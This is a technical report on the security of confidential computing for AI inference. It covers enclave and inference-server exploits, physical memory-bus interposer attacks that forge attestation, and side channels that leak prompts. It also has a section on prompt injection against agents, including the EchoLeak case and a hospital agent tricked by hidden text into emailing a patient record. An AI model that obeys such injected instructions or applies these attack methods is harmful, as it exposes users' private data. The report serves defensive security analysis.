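The operator or customer would first need a complete list of the inputs, including disk images, hardware tables, ports, shared memory and interrupts. Source-code analysis can produce a draft, and a modified hypervisor can record what a running VM requests. Any recorded request missing from the draft would reveal an input the analysis overlooked. The list should also state whether the guest includes each input in the measurement, authenticates it, checks its value or ignores it.

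Testers could then use a hostile hypervisor to falsify every input on the list. They should also change values in shared memory after the guest has checked them, and send interrupts at unexpected times. The guest would pass if it continued safely or shut down, because confidential computing does not promise availability. The most useful result to publish would be the share of inputs and driver code that the tests reached, along with the failures, since finding no crashes means little if the fuzzer never reached most of the drivers.

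The tests would have to run again after each change to the guest kernel, its drivers or its startup files, because any of these can add an input. Some inputs, most commonly the date, will remain impossible to check from inside the VM. Hess and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp's VMs use a time supplied by the user's device when they check whether a GPU's certificate information is still current. This prevents the host from influencing the result, but other services would need to find a trusted source of time.

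## Bugs and unsafe behaviour in the code inside

A confidential VM that rejects every false value from its host can still leak secrets while answering ordinary requests. The processor decrypts memory for any code running inside the TEE, including an attacker's instructions if a user's request exploits a bug and takes control of the program. Attestation does not reveal the takeover, because the measurement describes the program as the host loaded it.

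Such bugs matter even to a customer who worries only about the operator. The operator's staff can usually open an account and send requests like anyone else, so they could exploit a bug to get the secrets that memory encryption hides from them.

### Memory errors in enclaves

Programmers write most enclaves in C or C++, languages that do not stop a program from writing to the wrong part of its memory. Intel published a sample enclave with this kind of error. It added two large numbers and wrote the sum to an address supplied by the calling program, without checking that address. An attacker could supply malicious data as the first number, zero as the second, and an address on the enclave's stack for the sum. Adding zero would leave the data unchanged, and the enclave would write it over a return address, letting the attacker choose what the enclave ran next.

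In *TeeRex*, Cloosters, Rodler and Davi (2020) found this flaw with an automated tool that works out which inputs lead a program into a dangerous state. They analysed seven public SGX projects and found exploitable flaws in six, including fingerprint software used on Dell and Lenovo laptops. For each of the six, they built an attack that took control of the processor while it was running code inside the TEE.

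The exception was the contact-discovery service of the messaging app Signal. The paper describes its interface as comparatively small and simple. The number of functions open to outside callers cannot fully explain the difference, because Signal's enclave had seven and Intel's sample had six. Intel's sample accepted data containing memory addresses, which are hard to check.

One of the six vulnerable projects was sample code in Rust. The program outside the enclave held the address of a session object and passed it back with each request. The enclave rejected objects completely outside its memory but accepted those only partly outside. The researchers placed a fake object so that only its last byte was inside the enclave. The part that determined which code ran next was outside, where they could write anything. The developers fixed this by giving each session a number, so addresses no longer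 pass between the program and the enclave.

A common defence against memory errors is to load code at random addresses, which makes it harder for an attacker to find fragments to chain together. Biondo, Conti and colleagues defeated an SGX version of this defence in *The Guard's Dilemma* (2018). The defence left part of Intel's development kit at a known address, including code that restores the processor's registers after a call to the host. An attacker who had already found a suitable memory error could use that code to fill the registers with chosen values. The attack did not require control of the operating system or, in some cases, possibly even of the program that hosts the enclave.

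Later studies found many more bugs by fuzzing. *SGXFuzz* (Cloosters, Willbold and colleagues, 2022) reported 79 new bugs and vulnerabilities in 30 enclaves, and *Fuzzing SGX Enclaves via Host Program Mutations* reported 93 bugs in 30 SGX projects. The two samples may overlap, and not every bug is exploitable. Public projects include many demonstrations, so these counts are weak evidence of how often commercial cloud services have such flaws.

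### Flaws in inference servers

An AI inference server is usually much larger than these enclaves, and anyone allowed to use the model can send it input. Triton, the NVIDIA server that Schambach and colleagues ran in a confidential VM, had a serious chain of flaws until August 2025. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by researchers at a cloud security company, describes how an attacker without a login could exploit them:

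1. The attacker sends a very large request. Triton's error message reveals the name of a memory region that two of its own processes use to exchange data.
2. Triton lets users name a region of shared memory for their inputs and outputs. It did not check that the region belonged to the user, so the attacker could enter the internal name.
3. The attacker can then read and change Triton's internal data through ordinary requests, and potentially take over the server.

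Wiz withheld the details of the last step. It says the possible results include stolen models, exposed user data and manipulated answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, almost twelve weeks after the researchers reported them.

vLLM, an open-source inference engine, had a similar problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an invalid image produced an error message that revealed a memory address. This cut the number of guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from 4 billion to about eight, so one message gave away roughly 29 of 32 secret bits. The attacker could then use a memory error in an image decoder to run code on the server. OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* adds that the attack works against servers running a video model. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

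The table lists what an attacker could do after taking over such a server inside a confidential VM. Unlike the enclave results, these entries are inferred from how TEEs and inference servers work, not from testing these flaws inside a TEE.

| The attacker's next aim | Would a confidential VM prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Read the weights and other users' prompts | No, because the server handles both in plaintext |
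| Change the model's answers | No |
| Steal the key to the weights | No, if the key is still in the VM's memory |
| Obtain the key again from a VM running altered code | Yes, if the key-release service checks a measurement that covers that code |
| Read memory with the host's administrative tools | Yes |

Attestation could help before an attack if the measurement covers the inference server, because a customer can then refuse to send data to a version with a known flaw. Few customers in current clouds would benefit, because the measured startup chain usually ends before the server runs.

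Memory encryption also would not limit the damage from a bug in a model loader or GPU driver. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads a model's parameters could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. In their design, everyone can inspect the loader, but the weights arrive encrypted, so the data owner cannot check whether a model file contains an attack on the loader. A flaw in the GPU driver could be worse, because much of the driver runs in the guest kernel, which can read the memory of every program in the VM.

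### Errors that a safer language would not prevent

GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025) describes another Triton flaw that let an attacker run code by manipulating a model's name. In flaws of this type, a program puts a user's text into a command for the operating system, which also runs any extra commands hidden in the text. Rust would not have prevented this, because the program uses its memory correctly.

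The code inside can also handle authorisation incorrectly. According to OSV, a default vLLM installation requires no login. Administrators can require a secret key for each request, but one route processed an attacker's data before checking the key.

A program can also leak secrets while working as its developers intended. An engineer might record prompts to diagnose slow answers and send them to an ordinary logging service outside the TEE. *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026) lists unencrypted output as one of three common mistakes in dividing a program between a TEE and the outside. The other two are failing to check inputs and relying directly on memory that outsiders can change. *DITING* (2025), which presents a tool for finding such mistakes, notes that they have received little research.

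NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the data owner responsible for deciding what the system may log and the application developer responsible for following that decision. This division is sensible if the data owner knows what the software records by default. Crash reports and error messages may contain parts of a prompt even when the main log does not.

Debug modes are useful during development but let outsiders observe a running TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a TEE in debug mode can obtain the key to the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside any TEE. The key-release policy therefore has to reject TEEs in debug mode.

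The policy must also reject old images. Suppose a company replaces a vulnerable Triton image but forgets to remove the old measurement from its policy. A hostile operator, whom confidential computing is meant to keep out, could start the old image, let it pass attestation and receive the key, then exploit the published flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

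### Agents that follow an attacker's instructions

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a database, to carry out a task in several steps. It reads instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

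Suppose a hospital agent runs in a confidential VM and can read patient records and send email. A referral letter contains hidden text telling the agent to send the patient's full record to a certain address "to confirm the appointment". If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the record even though the hardware works correctly, because the attested program makes the request and its own credentials authorise it. Encryption protects the record in transit but doesn't stop the attacker from reading it as the recipient. This is inferred from how TEEs work, not from a test of an injected agent inside one.

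A TEE can still protect an agent from the operator. Forough and colleagues define "tool-call integrity" as the assurance that nobody controlling the infrastructure has altered a request to a tool. They describe a design in which the agent, its memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool use share one TEE. This prevents the operator from changing, for example, the email address in a request, but the hardware cannot detect whether the agent chose the wrong address.

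Ordinary software has to make that judgement. The hospital could let the agent email addresses already in the patient's file, but require a member of staff to approve any others. These rules must be in code that the model cannot change, because injected text could make the model ignore a rule in its prompt. Even then, an attacker might get a secret out through a permitted tool, for example by making the agent include it in a web search.

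### What the remedies remove and leave

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Most memory errors in the code that developers rewrite | C and C++ libraries, unchecked outside addresses, logic errors |
| Smaller image | Flaws in components the service does not need | Flaws in the server, driver and decoders it does need |
| Splitting into components | One component's access to every secret | Flaws in how the components communicate |
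| Limits on outbound traffic | Direct connections to an attacker's machine | Leaks through answers and permitted tools |
| Audit | Some flaws of any kind, including logic errors | Flaws the auditors miss and flaws in later versions |

To make the software image smaller, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty file system and adding only the libraries the program needs. A service that handles only text could leave out image decoders like the one in the vLLM attack. A video service needs its decoders, but it could run them in a separate TEE without the weights or any keys. An attacker who took over a decoder would see only the files passing through it.

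Splitting software into components helps only if they check the data they receive from each other. Triton already ran model code in a separate process, but the attackers in Wiz's scenario could reach the memory the two processes shared.

Limits on outbound data protect weights better than they protect prompts, because weights are much larger. Suppose a server normally sends 50 tokens a second to each of 1,000 users, at about 4 bytes per token, for a total of 200 kilobytes a second. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, so copying it out at that rate would take about 46 days, even if the attacker used the server's entire output. Copying out a 2-kilobyte prompt would take a hundredth of a second.

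An attacker who controls the guest kernel can switch off a limit on outgoing traffic that is enforced inside the VM. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a Triton flaw that, combined with others, gave an attacker the highest user privileges. A limit enforced on the host survives a compromise of the guest kernel but doesn't protect against the operator, who controls the host. A customer who wants protection from both attackers needs both limits, or a separate TEE that handles all outgoing traffic.

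### Isolation also hinders defenders

On an ordinary cloud server, a security team that suspects a break-in can copy the VM's memory from outside and look for the attacker's code. A confidential VM prevents this, because the protection that stops a spying administrator from reading its memory also applies to investigators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that TEEs disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which prevents outsiders from monitoring the program.

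NVIDIA assigns monitoring and incident response to the platform operator, even though the operator must not see the VM's decrypted memory. The operator can notice unusual traffic or a crash but cannot find out which prompts an attacker read. Shutting down the VM stops the attack but also destroys the evidence in memory.

Isolation also slows the search for bugs. *SGXFuzz* had to extract enclave code and run it outside SGX, because fuzzing requires tracking which parts of a program each input reaches. Developers of confidential VMs can similarly test the same image in an ordinary VM with artificial data, but this may miss faults that occur only with the confidential features turned on.

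Monitoring has to move inside the TEE, and designers have to plan it before launch. The image could record events such as new processes, failed logins and the size of each answer, without recording prompts. It could encrypt those records to a key the data owner holds and send them out continuously so that an intruder cannot erase them. A remote login for investigators would be more flexible, but an attacker could use it too. Monitoring software also adds code that may contain bugs.

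The model owner can limit an incident by having the key-release service reject the affected image. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a TEE needs to decrypt the weights. Both measures prevent new VMs from obtaining the key, but a compromised VM that already has it will keep running until somebody stops it.

### Evidence for trusting a particular image

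A customer first needs a complete list of the image's components and their versions, tied to the measurement in the attestation report. The customer can then check the list against public vulnerability databases every day. The key-release policy should accept only measurements of images without known serious flaws, and the policy's history should show how quickly the company removed earlier images that had such flaws.

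Reviewers should then examine that exact software image, including its logging, authorisation and debug settings. They should also fuzz every component that reads prompts, images or model files. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND recommends that owners of models at its highest security level employ a team of experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

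Some bugs will remain, so the most informative test would assume that an attacker has already exploited one. Testers could put artificial secrets in the image, give an attack team control of the inference server, and measure how much the team can extract and how long the defenders take to notice. A good result would show that the splitting, traffic limits and monitoring still work when the server is compromised.

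An agent needs its own test with documents that contain injected instructions. If none of 300 randomly chosen attacks succeeds, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. This estimate does not apply to real attackers, who can keep rewriting a document until it works, so testers should be allowed to do the same, and the agent should have no tool that could send out a secret without a separate check.

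## Attackers who can touch the server

Even a flawless program in a fully updated TEE keeps its data in memory chips that people in the server room can reach. Vendors rely on the data centre's physical security to prevent most attacks on those chips, but that security does not stop a hostile operator.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four such attacks that use cheap equipment. Each relies on an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe or alter the traffic.

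### Repeated ciphertexts and stale data

The attacks exploit two design choices in the memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. It also lacks freshness, so the processor cannot verify that the data it reads back is the latest version.

Suppose a program in a TEE records whether each of two users may open a file. One user's permission is at address 500 and the other's is at address 501.

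| Step | Address | What the program writes | Ciphertext then in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Allowed | K7 |
| 2 | 500 | Refused | Q2 |
| 3 | 500 | Allowed | K7 |
| 4 | 501 | Allowed | M9 |
| 5 | 500 | Refused | K7, because an attacker discarded the write |

An attacker watching the memory sees K7 return in step 3 and learns that the permission is the same as in step 1. If the attacker also knows that every user starts with permission, they can infer that K7 means "allowed". They can build a dictionary of ciphertexts this way without breaking the cipher. The dictionary works for only one address, because the address affects the ciphertext, as step 4 shows.

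In step 5, the program withdraws permission, but the new ciphertext, Q2, never reaches the memory. When the program next checks, the processor decrypts K7 and reads "allowed". It detects no error, because K7 is a genuine ciphertext that it once wrote to that address.

Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, protected against both problems. Intel dropped that protection on servers, which let it raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*.

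### Recognising a secret key

WireTap and TEE.fail use passive interposers, which only observe traffic. WireTap, published in September 2025, extracted a signing key from SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025). TEE.fail followed four weeks later and works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail interposer from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals with outdated laboratory instruments.

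Attackers obtained Intel's attestation key by watching the processor sign a single report. Each signature uses a secret one-time number, *k*. To save time, the software first fills a table with precalculated results, then processes *k* a few bits at a time, using one table entry for each piece. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the software writes it. When an entry's ciphertext appears again, it reveals the matching bits of *k*. If each piece has 4 bits, the table has 16 entries and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number.

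Knowing *k* is enough to calculate the permanent key, *d*. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* × *k* = *z* + *r* × *d* (modulo *n*)

Here *z* comes from the signed message and *n* is a public constant. With *k* known, *d* is the only unknown.

The attacker needs control of the host's software as well as an interposer on the machine. A TDX server needs at least eight memory modules, and the researchers could watch only one channel. They changed the operating system's kernel so that the relevant data landed on that channel, forced the processor to fetch it from memory instead of its cache, and controlled the timing of the enclave's execution. A cloud operator can control the host's software and has physical access to the machine.

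Chuang and colleagues also extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, the encryption library, inside an AMD confidential VM. AMD's ciphertext hiding was enabled, but it does not stop a probe on the memory bus.

### Changing what the processor reads back

Battering RAM and DDRop use active interposers, which interfere with the traffic. Battering RAM, also from September 2025, makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. The same researchers used this kind of trick in their 2024 BadRAM attack, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during startup checks and redirects addresses afterwards. KU Leuven, which led the work, says the attack leaves no trace.

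Battering RAM does more damage to SGX than to SEV-SNP. All SGX enclaves on a server share one memory key, so an attacker can redirect a victim's ciphertext into its own enclave and read the plaintext. SEV-SNP uses a separate key for each VM, which prevents this, but the attacker can still restore old data and falsify a VM's attestation.

DDR5 handles commands differently, which makes Battering RAM's address trick impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to exploit the lack of freshness. An interposer causes a transmission error during a write and blocks the memory module's error signal, so the module discards the write without the processor detecting the error.

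They used this to take control of the tables that translate a TDX VM's addresses:

1. The hypervisor gives Intel's TDX module a page of memory for a new table.
2. The module writes empty entries to the page, and the interposer discards them.
3. The page still holds old data that the attacker prepared, and the processor decrypts it into valid table entries.
4. The attacker's own VM can now reach any address in the server's memory.

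From there, the researchers switched on debugging for a victim's VM. They could only overwrite its settings with random-looking data, so each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The hypervisor then copied the VM's memory in plaintext and restored the original settings, leaving the VM's attestation unchanged. In another test, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a trusted one, and the TDX module put the false measurement in a valid report.

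| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Cost of equipment | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Interposer | Passive | Active | Passive | Active |
| Software the attacker must also control | Operating system | Operating system or hypervisor | Operating system | Hypervisor and boot firmware |
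| Systems affected | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA GPU attestation through TDX | TDX, SGX, SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Stolen signing key, forged reports | Access to SGX memory, false SEV-SNP attestation | Stolen signing keys, forged reports | Access to TDX memory, forged TDX reports |

DDRop has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP than on TDX, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

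Published estimates of how long TEE.fail takes differ. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a three-minute attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. On either estimate, an attacker could finish during an ordinary maintenance visit. DDRop requires only one visit to install the board, after which the attacker can do the rest remotely through software.

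### Borrowed GPU reports

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads, without tampering with a GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that a GPU's attestation report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but does not tie that GPU to a particular VM. Chuang and colleagues took a valid report from a GPU in one computer and presented it as if it came from another. They combined it with a forged TDX report and ran two applications, a service for hosting programming notebooks and a chatbot interface, without any TEE protection. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation even though their data was unencrypted.

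Tying each GPU report to one VM would prevent attackers from borrowing GPU reports, but it probably wouldn't prevent the underlying attack. The VM holds the session keys for its traffic with the GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can run the VM's software outside a TEE, connect it to a real GPU in confidential mode, and read every prompt before encrypting it for the GPU.

### Why one stolen key affects other machines

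TEE.fail extracts the key that an Intel enclave uses to certify other attestation keys on the same server. With this key, the researchers could create their own attestation keys and sign reports for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust status.

A customer's check normally establishes that a report comes from a genuine, updated Intel machine, but not which one. An attacker can therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and impersonate a service that runs elsewhere. The attacker still needs users' data to reach the server. A dishonest company that runs a service already receives its users' data, and a network that admits any attested machine will send data to the attacker's server automatically.

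Breaking one machine was enough to expose data from all of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its computations private, because its validators (the computers that run the network) all share one master key inside SGX enclaves. The WireTap attack used a forged report to join the test network and receive the secret from which the network derives its keys. Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key by reading a validator's private key from memory.

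Intel can revoke a stolen key if it learns of the theft. But an attacker who extracts a key from their own server has no reason to report it, so the server keeps its fully updated status.

### The vendors' replies

Intel does not dispute the results. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access, and that it stated this limit in 2021. It therefore does not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the researchers extended WireTap to its DDR5 servers, but it does not change its position.

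AMD also considers TEE.fail out of scope and plans no mitigation. It took the same position on attacks like Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies repeated their positions after DDRop. NVIDIA's published threat model also excludes physical attacks, but that exclusion does not fully address the finding, because the borrowed attestation report came from a GPU that had not been physically attacked.

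Vendors sometimes fix vulnerabilities that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different physical attack, which could let someone run code on the company's security processor. AMD said that this attack was outside its threat model but still issued firmware fixes in December 2025. The memory attacks have no comparable fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors, so current servers will remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

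### Testing the exclusion by cost

The Confidential Computing Consortium wants to make attacks by the machine's owner economically unviable, so the price of an attack matters. Chuang and colleagues cite an estimate of around $170,000 for the equipment, which they attribute to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). TEE.fail reduced this to under $1,000, and DDRop's parts cost about a thousandth of the 2019 estimate.

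Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting a secret worth $1 million to them. The expected gain is $50,000, which is less than the price of the older equipment but 50 times the price of TEE.fail's. The cost of equipment therefore no longer protects valuable secrets. DDRop's $159 excludes labour and research, but the team has published its designs and firmware, so later attackers will not have to repeat most of that work.

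For a technician, the risk of prison could easily outweigh an expected gain of $50,000. But a hostile operator can install the board in private and already controls the host's software. So by the Consortium's own standard, it is defensible to leave out physical attacks by outsiders and most employees, but not those by an operator against its own customers.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential VMs at Google. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary altogether. In her view, the technology's purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A large provider would not order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

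This is a good reason to trust a large cloud company not to plant interposers, but it relies on the company's reputation and the number of people who would have to keep quiet, rather than on encryption. It also provides little assurance against a government that can force a few employees to cooperate in secret.

### When the machine's owner is a stranger

Large cloud providers put physical obstacles in an attacker's way. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Decentralised compute markets have nothing equivalent, and they pay strangers to run other people's workloads on their own servers, often at home or in rented rack space.

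*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) describes Targon, a market of this kind that rents out GPUs and runs AI models. Targon gives each of its anonymous hardware providers an encrypted confidential VM, which a key service unlocks only after attestation. The service ties the VM to the provider's internet address and repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes.

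The paper assumes that an adversary with "full physical control of the host machine" cannot forge attestation signatures, but TEE.fail had shown nine months earlier that physical control can make forgery possible. The paper recommends two generations of Intel processors, both of which are among the platforms Intel lists in its reply to TEE.fail. Two Intel employees co-wrote the paper, though Intel tells customers elsewhere that its memory encryption is not designed to withstand an adversary with that much physical control.

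Targon's other checks would probably not stop a forger. Each repeated attestation includes a new random number, but someone with the signing key can sign a new report every time. The provider could also send forged reports from its usual IP address. Nobody has published such an attack on Targon, so this is an inference from its design.

Adding operators makes wrong answers easier to catch but leaks more likely. If 50 operators run the same computation on the same secret data, one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but any one of the 50 can leak the data. If each operator independently has a 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. A market could reduce the risk by sending each customer's data to only one operator, but the customer would still have to trust a stranger.

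### What defences can do now

Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered data but does not make ciphertexts vary, so an attacker using WireTap or TEE.fail could still recognise repeated values. Intel offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which use DDR5, so it is unavailable on the DDR4 machines that Battering RAM broke. Against DDRop, the mode protects a victim's VM from tampering by another VM, but attackers can still forge the measurement of a VM they control.

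Interposers are also getting harder to detect. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, which an alert operator might notice, but DDRop's board is small and runs at full speed. Regular inspections of the memory slots could find one, but the operator would have to allow them, so this defence works only against outsiders and rogue staff. Operators should also inspect new memory modules, because someone could fit an interposer during delivery.

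Processors could detect some tampering themselves. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that AMD will add a layer of sensors to some of its Versal chips. The chips stop working if someone removes the layer. These are not server processors, and samples are not due until the second half of 2027. The sensors guard the chip itself, so an interposer next to a memory module would probably not trigger them.

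The most useful defence available today is to accept reports only from machines in known locations. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors in guarded buildings. A key extracted from a processor at home would then be useless, because that processor would not be on the list. Intel's ownership endorsements, which are signed statements linking a machine to a named owner, could help build such a list. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates its old endorsements, which helps an owner recover after a theft.

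Cloud providers do not yet consistently offer proof that a VM runs in their cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Microsoft's Azure signs a statement to this effect, but Google does not for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP VMs. Its author could start Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get an attestation report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

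A list of approved machines identifies who is responsible for a server but does not show that nobody has opened it. Admitting only approved locations also defeats part of the purpose of a market meant to be open to everyone.

### What would settle the dispute

New hardware could make the exclusion unnecessary, but it would have to encrypt the same value differently each time and detect old data, across terabytes of memory and without slowing AI workloads too much. Because DDRop's designs are public, independent laboratories could test a new processor by fitting a similar board and checking that the processor stops when the board drops a write. They would also need a passive interposer to confirm that ciphertexts no longer repeat.

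Intel has not announced such a change. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the company will concentrate on TDX and add secure connections to devices, quantum-resistant cryptography and better attestation. None of these would restore freshness. Another option is to put the main memory in the same package as the processor, as GPU makers already do, which leaves no slot for an interposer. This would limit how much memory a server could have and make the memory harder to replace.

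Until then, the dispute is mostly about how well data centres keep attackers out, and providers could measure this. They could hire testers to place harmless dummy boards in working servers without warning the local staff, then publish how many boards the staff found and how long it took. If the staff found nearly all of them within hours, customers would have good reason to rely on the building's security to stop a rogue technician. If boards stayed in place for months, excluding physical attacks from the threat model would be unreasonable even for customers who trust the company.

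Intel could publish how many attestation keys it has revoked for suspected theft. Services could look for one processor's identity appearing in two places at once, a likely sign that somebody has copied its key. Neither measure would detect a careful operator that attacks only its own customers on its own machines.

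## What memory access and timing reveal about an AI workload

The interposer attacks require opening the server, but a hostile operator can also learn a lot with software alone. Memory encryption hides what a program reads and writes, but not which addresses the program uses or how long it takes. If either depends on secret data, it reveals something about that data.

A confidential VM shares the processor with its host. The processor keeps recently used data in its cache, a small, fast memory. Reading a line from the cache is faster than reading it from main memory, so timing these reads can show which lines a program has used recently. The hypervisor also manages memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and can sometimes detect when the VM uses one. Vendors mostly leave protection against these side channels to whoever writes the software inside the TEE.

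### Which steps depend on the text

For most of its work, a standard language model multiplies lists of numbers by the same weight matrices in the same order for every token, so the memory addresses it accesses don't depend on the token. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the tokenizer, which works directly on the user's text and looks up entries in tables at every step. Several other steps also vary with the text.

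| Step | What varies | What an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Vocabulary entries read | The prompt |
| Embedding lookup, which fetches the numbers that represent a token | Row of the table read | The prompt and the answer |
| Expert routing, which sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks | Sub-networks used | Parts of the prompt and the answer |
| Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them | Number of drafts accepted, and so the timing | How predictable the text is |
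| Caching of earlier prompts | Whether the server can reuse earlier work | Whether somebody sent the same text before |
| Detokenization, which turns tokens back into text | Vocabulary entries read | The answer |
| Stopping | Number of tokens generated | The language or type of answer |

Tokenization and detokenization normally run on the CPU, whose cache the host shares. The steps in between usually run on the GPU, where confidential mode hides most activity from the host, although the host can still time these steps.

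### How a lookup gives away a word

A tokenizer looks up each piece of text in its vocabulary and returns the matching number. Searching the whole vocabulary would be slow, so many programs use a hash table. A hash function turns the text into a bucket number, and the program compares the text with each entry in that bucket until it finds a match.

Suppose the hash function simply counts letters, and the vocabulary has seven words, each on its own page of memory.

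| Bucket | Entries, in the order the program checks them |
|---|---|
| 2 letters | "is" (page 40), "my" (page 17) |
| 3 letters | "dog" (page 23), "hip" (page 58), "ill" (page 31) |
| 5 letters | "heals" (page 12), "aches" (page 66) |

For the prompt "my hip aches", the program uses pages 40 and 17 to find "my", 23 and 58 to find "hip", and 12 and 66 to find "aches". Each search ends on the page that holds the word, so the last pages of the three searches (17, 58 and 66) reveal the prompt. The host can tell where a search ends by watching for a page that the program uses after every search.

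The host can infer the words in a prompt from which memory pages are used, without decrypting any text. It needs only the vocabulary, the hash function and a map of which page holds which word. Popular models have public vocabularies, and the hash function is in public source code. With some work, the host can build the map by sending its own prompts and watching which pages are used.

### Reading prompts from an Intel TDX machine

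*TDXRay*, a 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy paper by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, demonstrates this attack on unmodified TDX VMs. The attacker controls the hypervisor but has no physical access to the server and no help from software inside the VM.

The researchers found ways around two of TDX's defences: its protected address tables and the fixed pattern it returns when the hypervisor tries to read private memory.

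To manage memory, the hypervisor can have Intel's TDX module temporarily block a page. When the VM next tries to use that page, the VM stops and the hypervisor learns which page it tried to use. A hypervisor that keeps all but one of the relevant pages blocked therefore gets an ordered list of the pages the VM uses.

The fixed pattern hides the data, but the host can still measure how long a line takes to arrive. The host waited about 350 processor cycles for a line that the VM had not used. On the newest processor the researchers tested, it waited over 150 cycles longer if the VM had read the line, and longer still if the VM had written to it. The host can measure this difference from any core. The researchers also found two signals that reveal cache use without precise timing.

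The host could not identify a token in a real vocabulary from page numbers alone. Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens took up 2,175 pages, or about 59 tokens per page, so the host also has to find out which lines within the page the VM used. If two tokens remain possible, the host can often tell them apart from the entries checked earlier, which reveal the bucket the program was searching.

The researchers found the leaks on three generations of Intel's Xeon server processors and attacked language models on the newest, a Xeon 6736P. They ran the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source inference program. Building the map for Llama 3.2 took about six hours, and the map stays valid until the program restarts. After that, the attacker needs to observe each user's prompt only once.

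| Result from a single observation | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with a similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| US Social Security numbers recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Complete credit card details recovered exactly | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Similarity here is 1 − *e*/*n*, where *e* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the recovered text into the original and *n* is the length of the longer text. The last two rows come from a separate test with 500 invented personal profiles.

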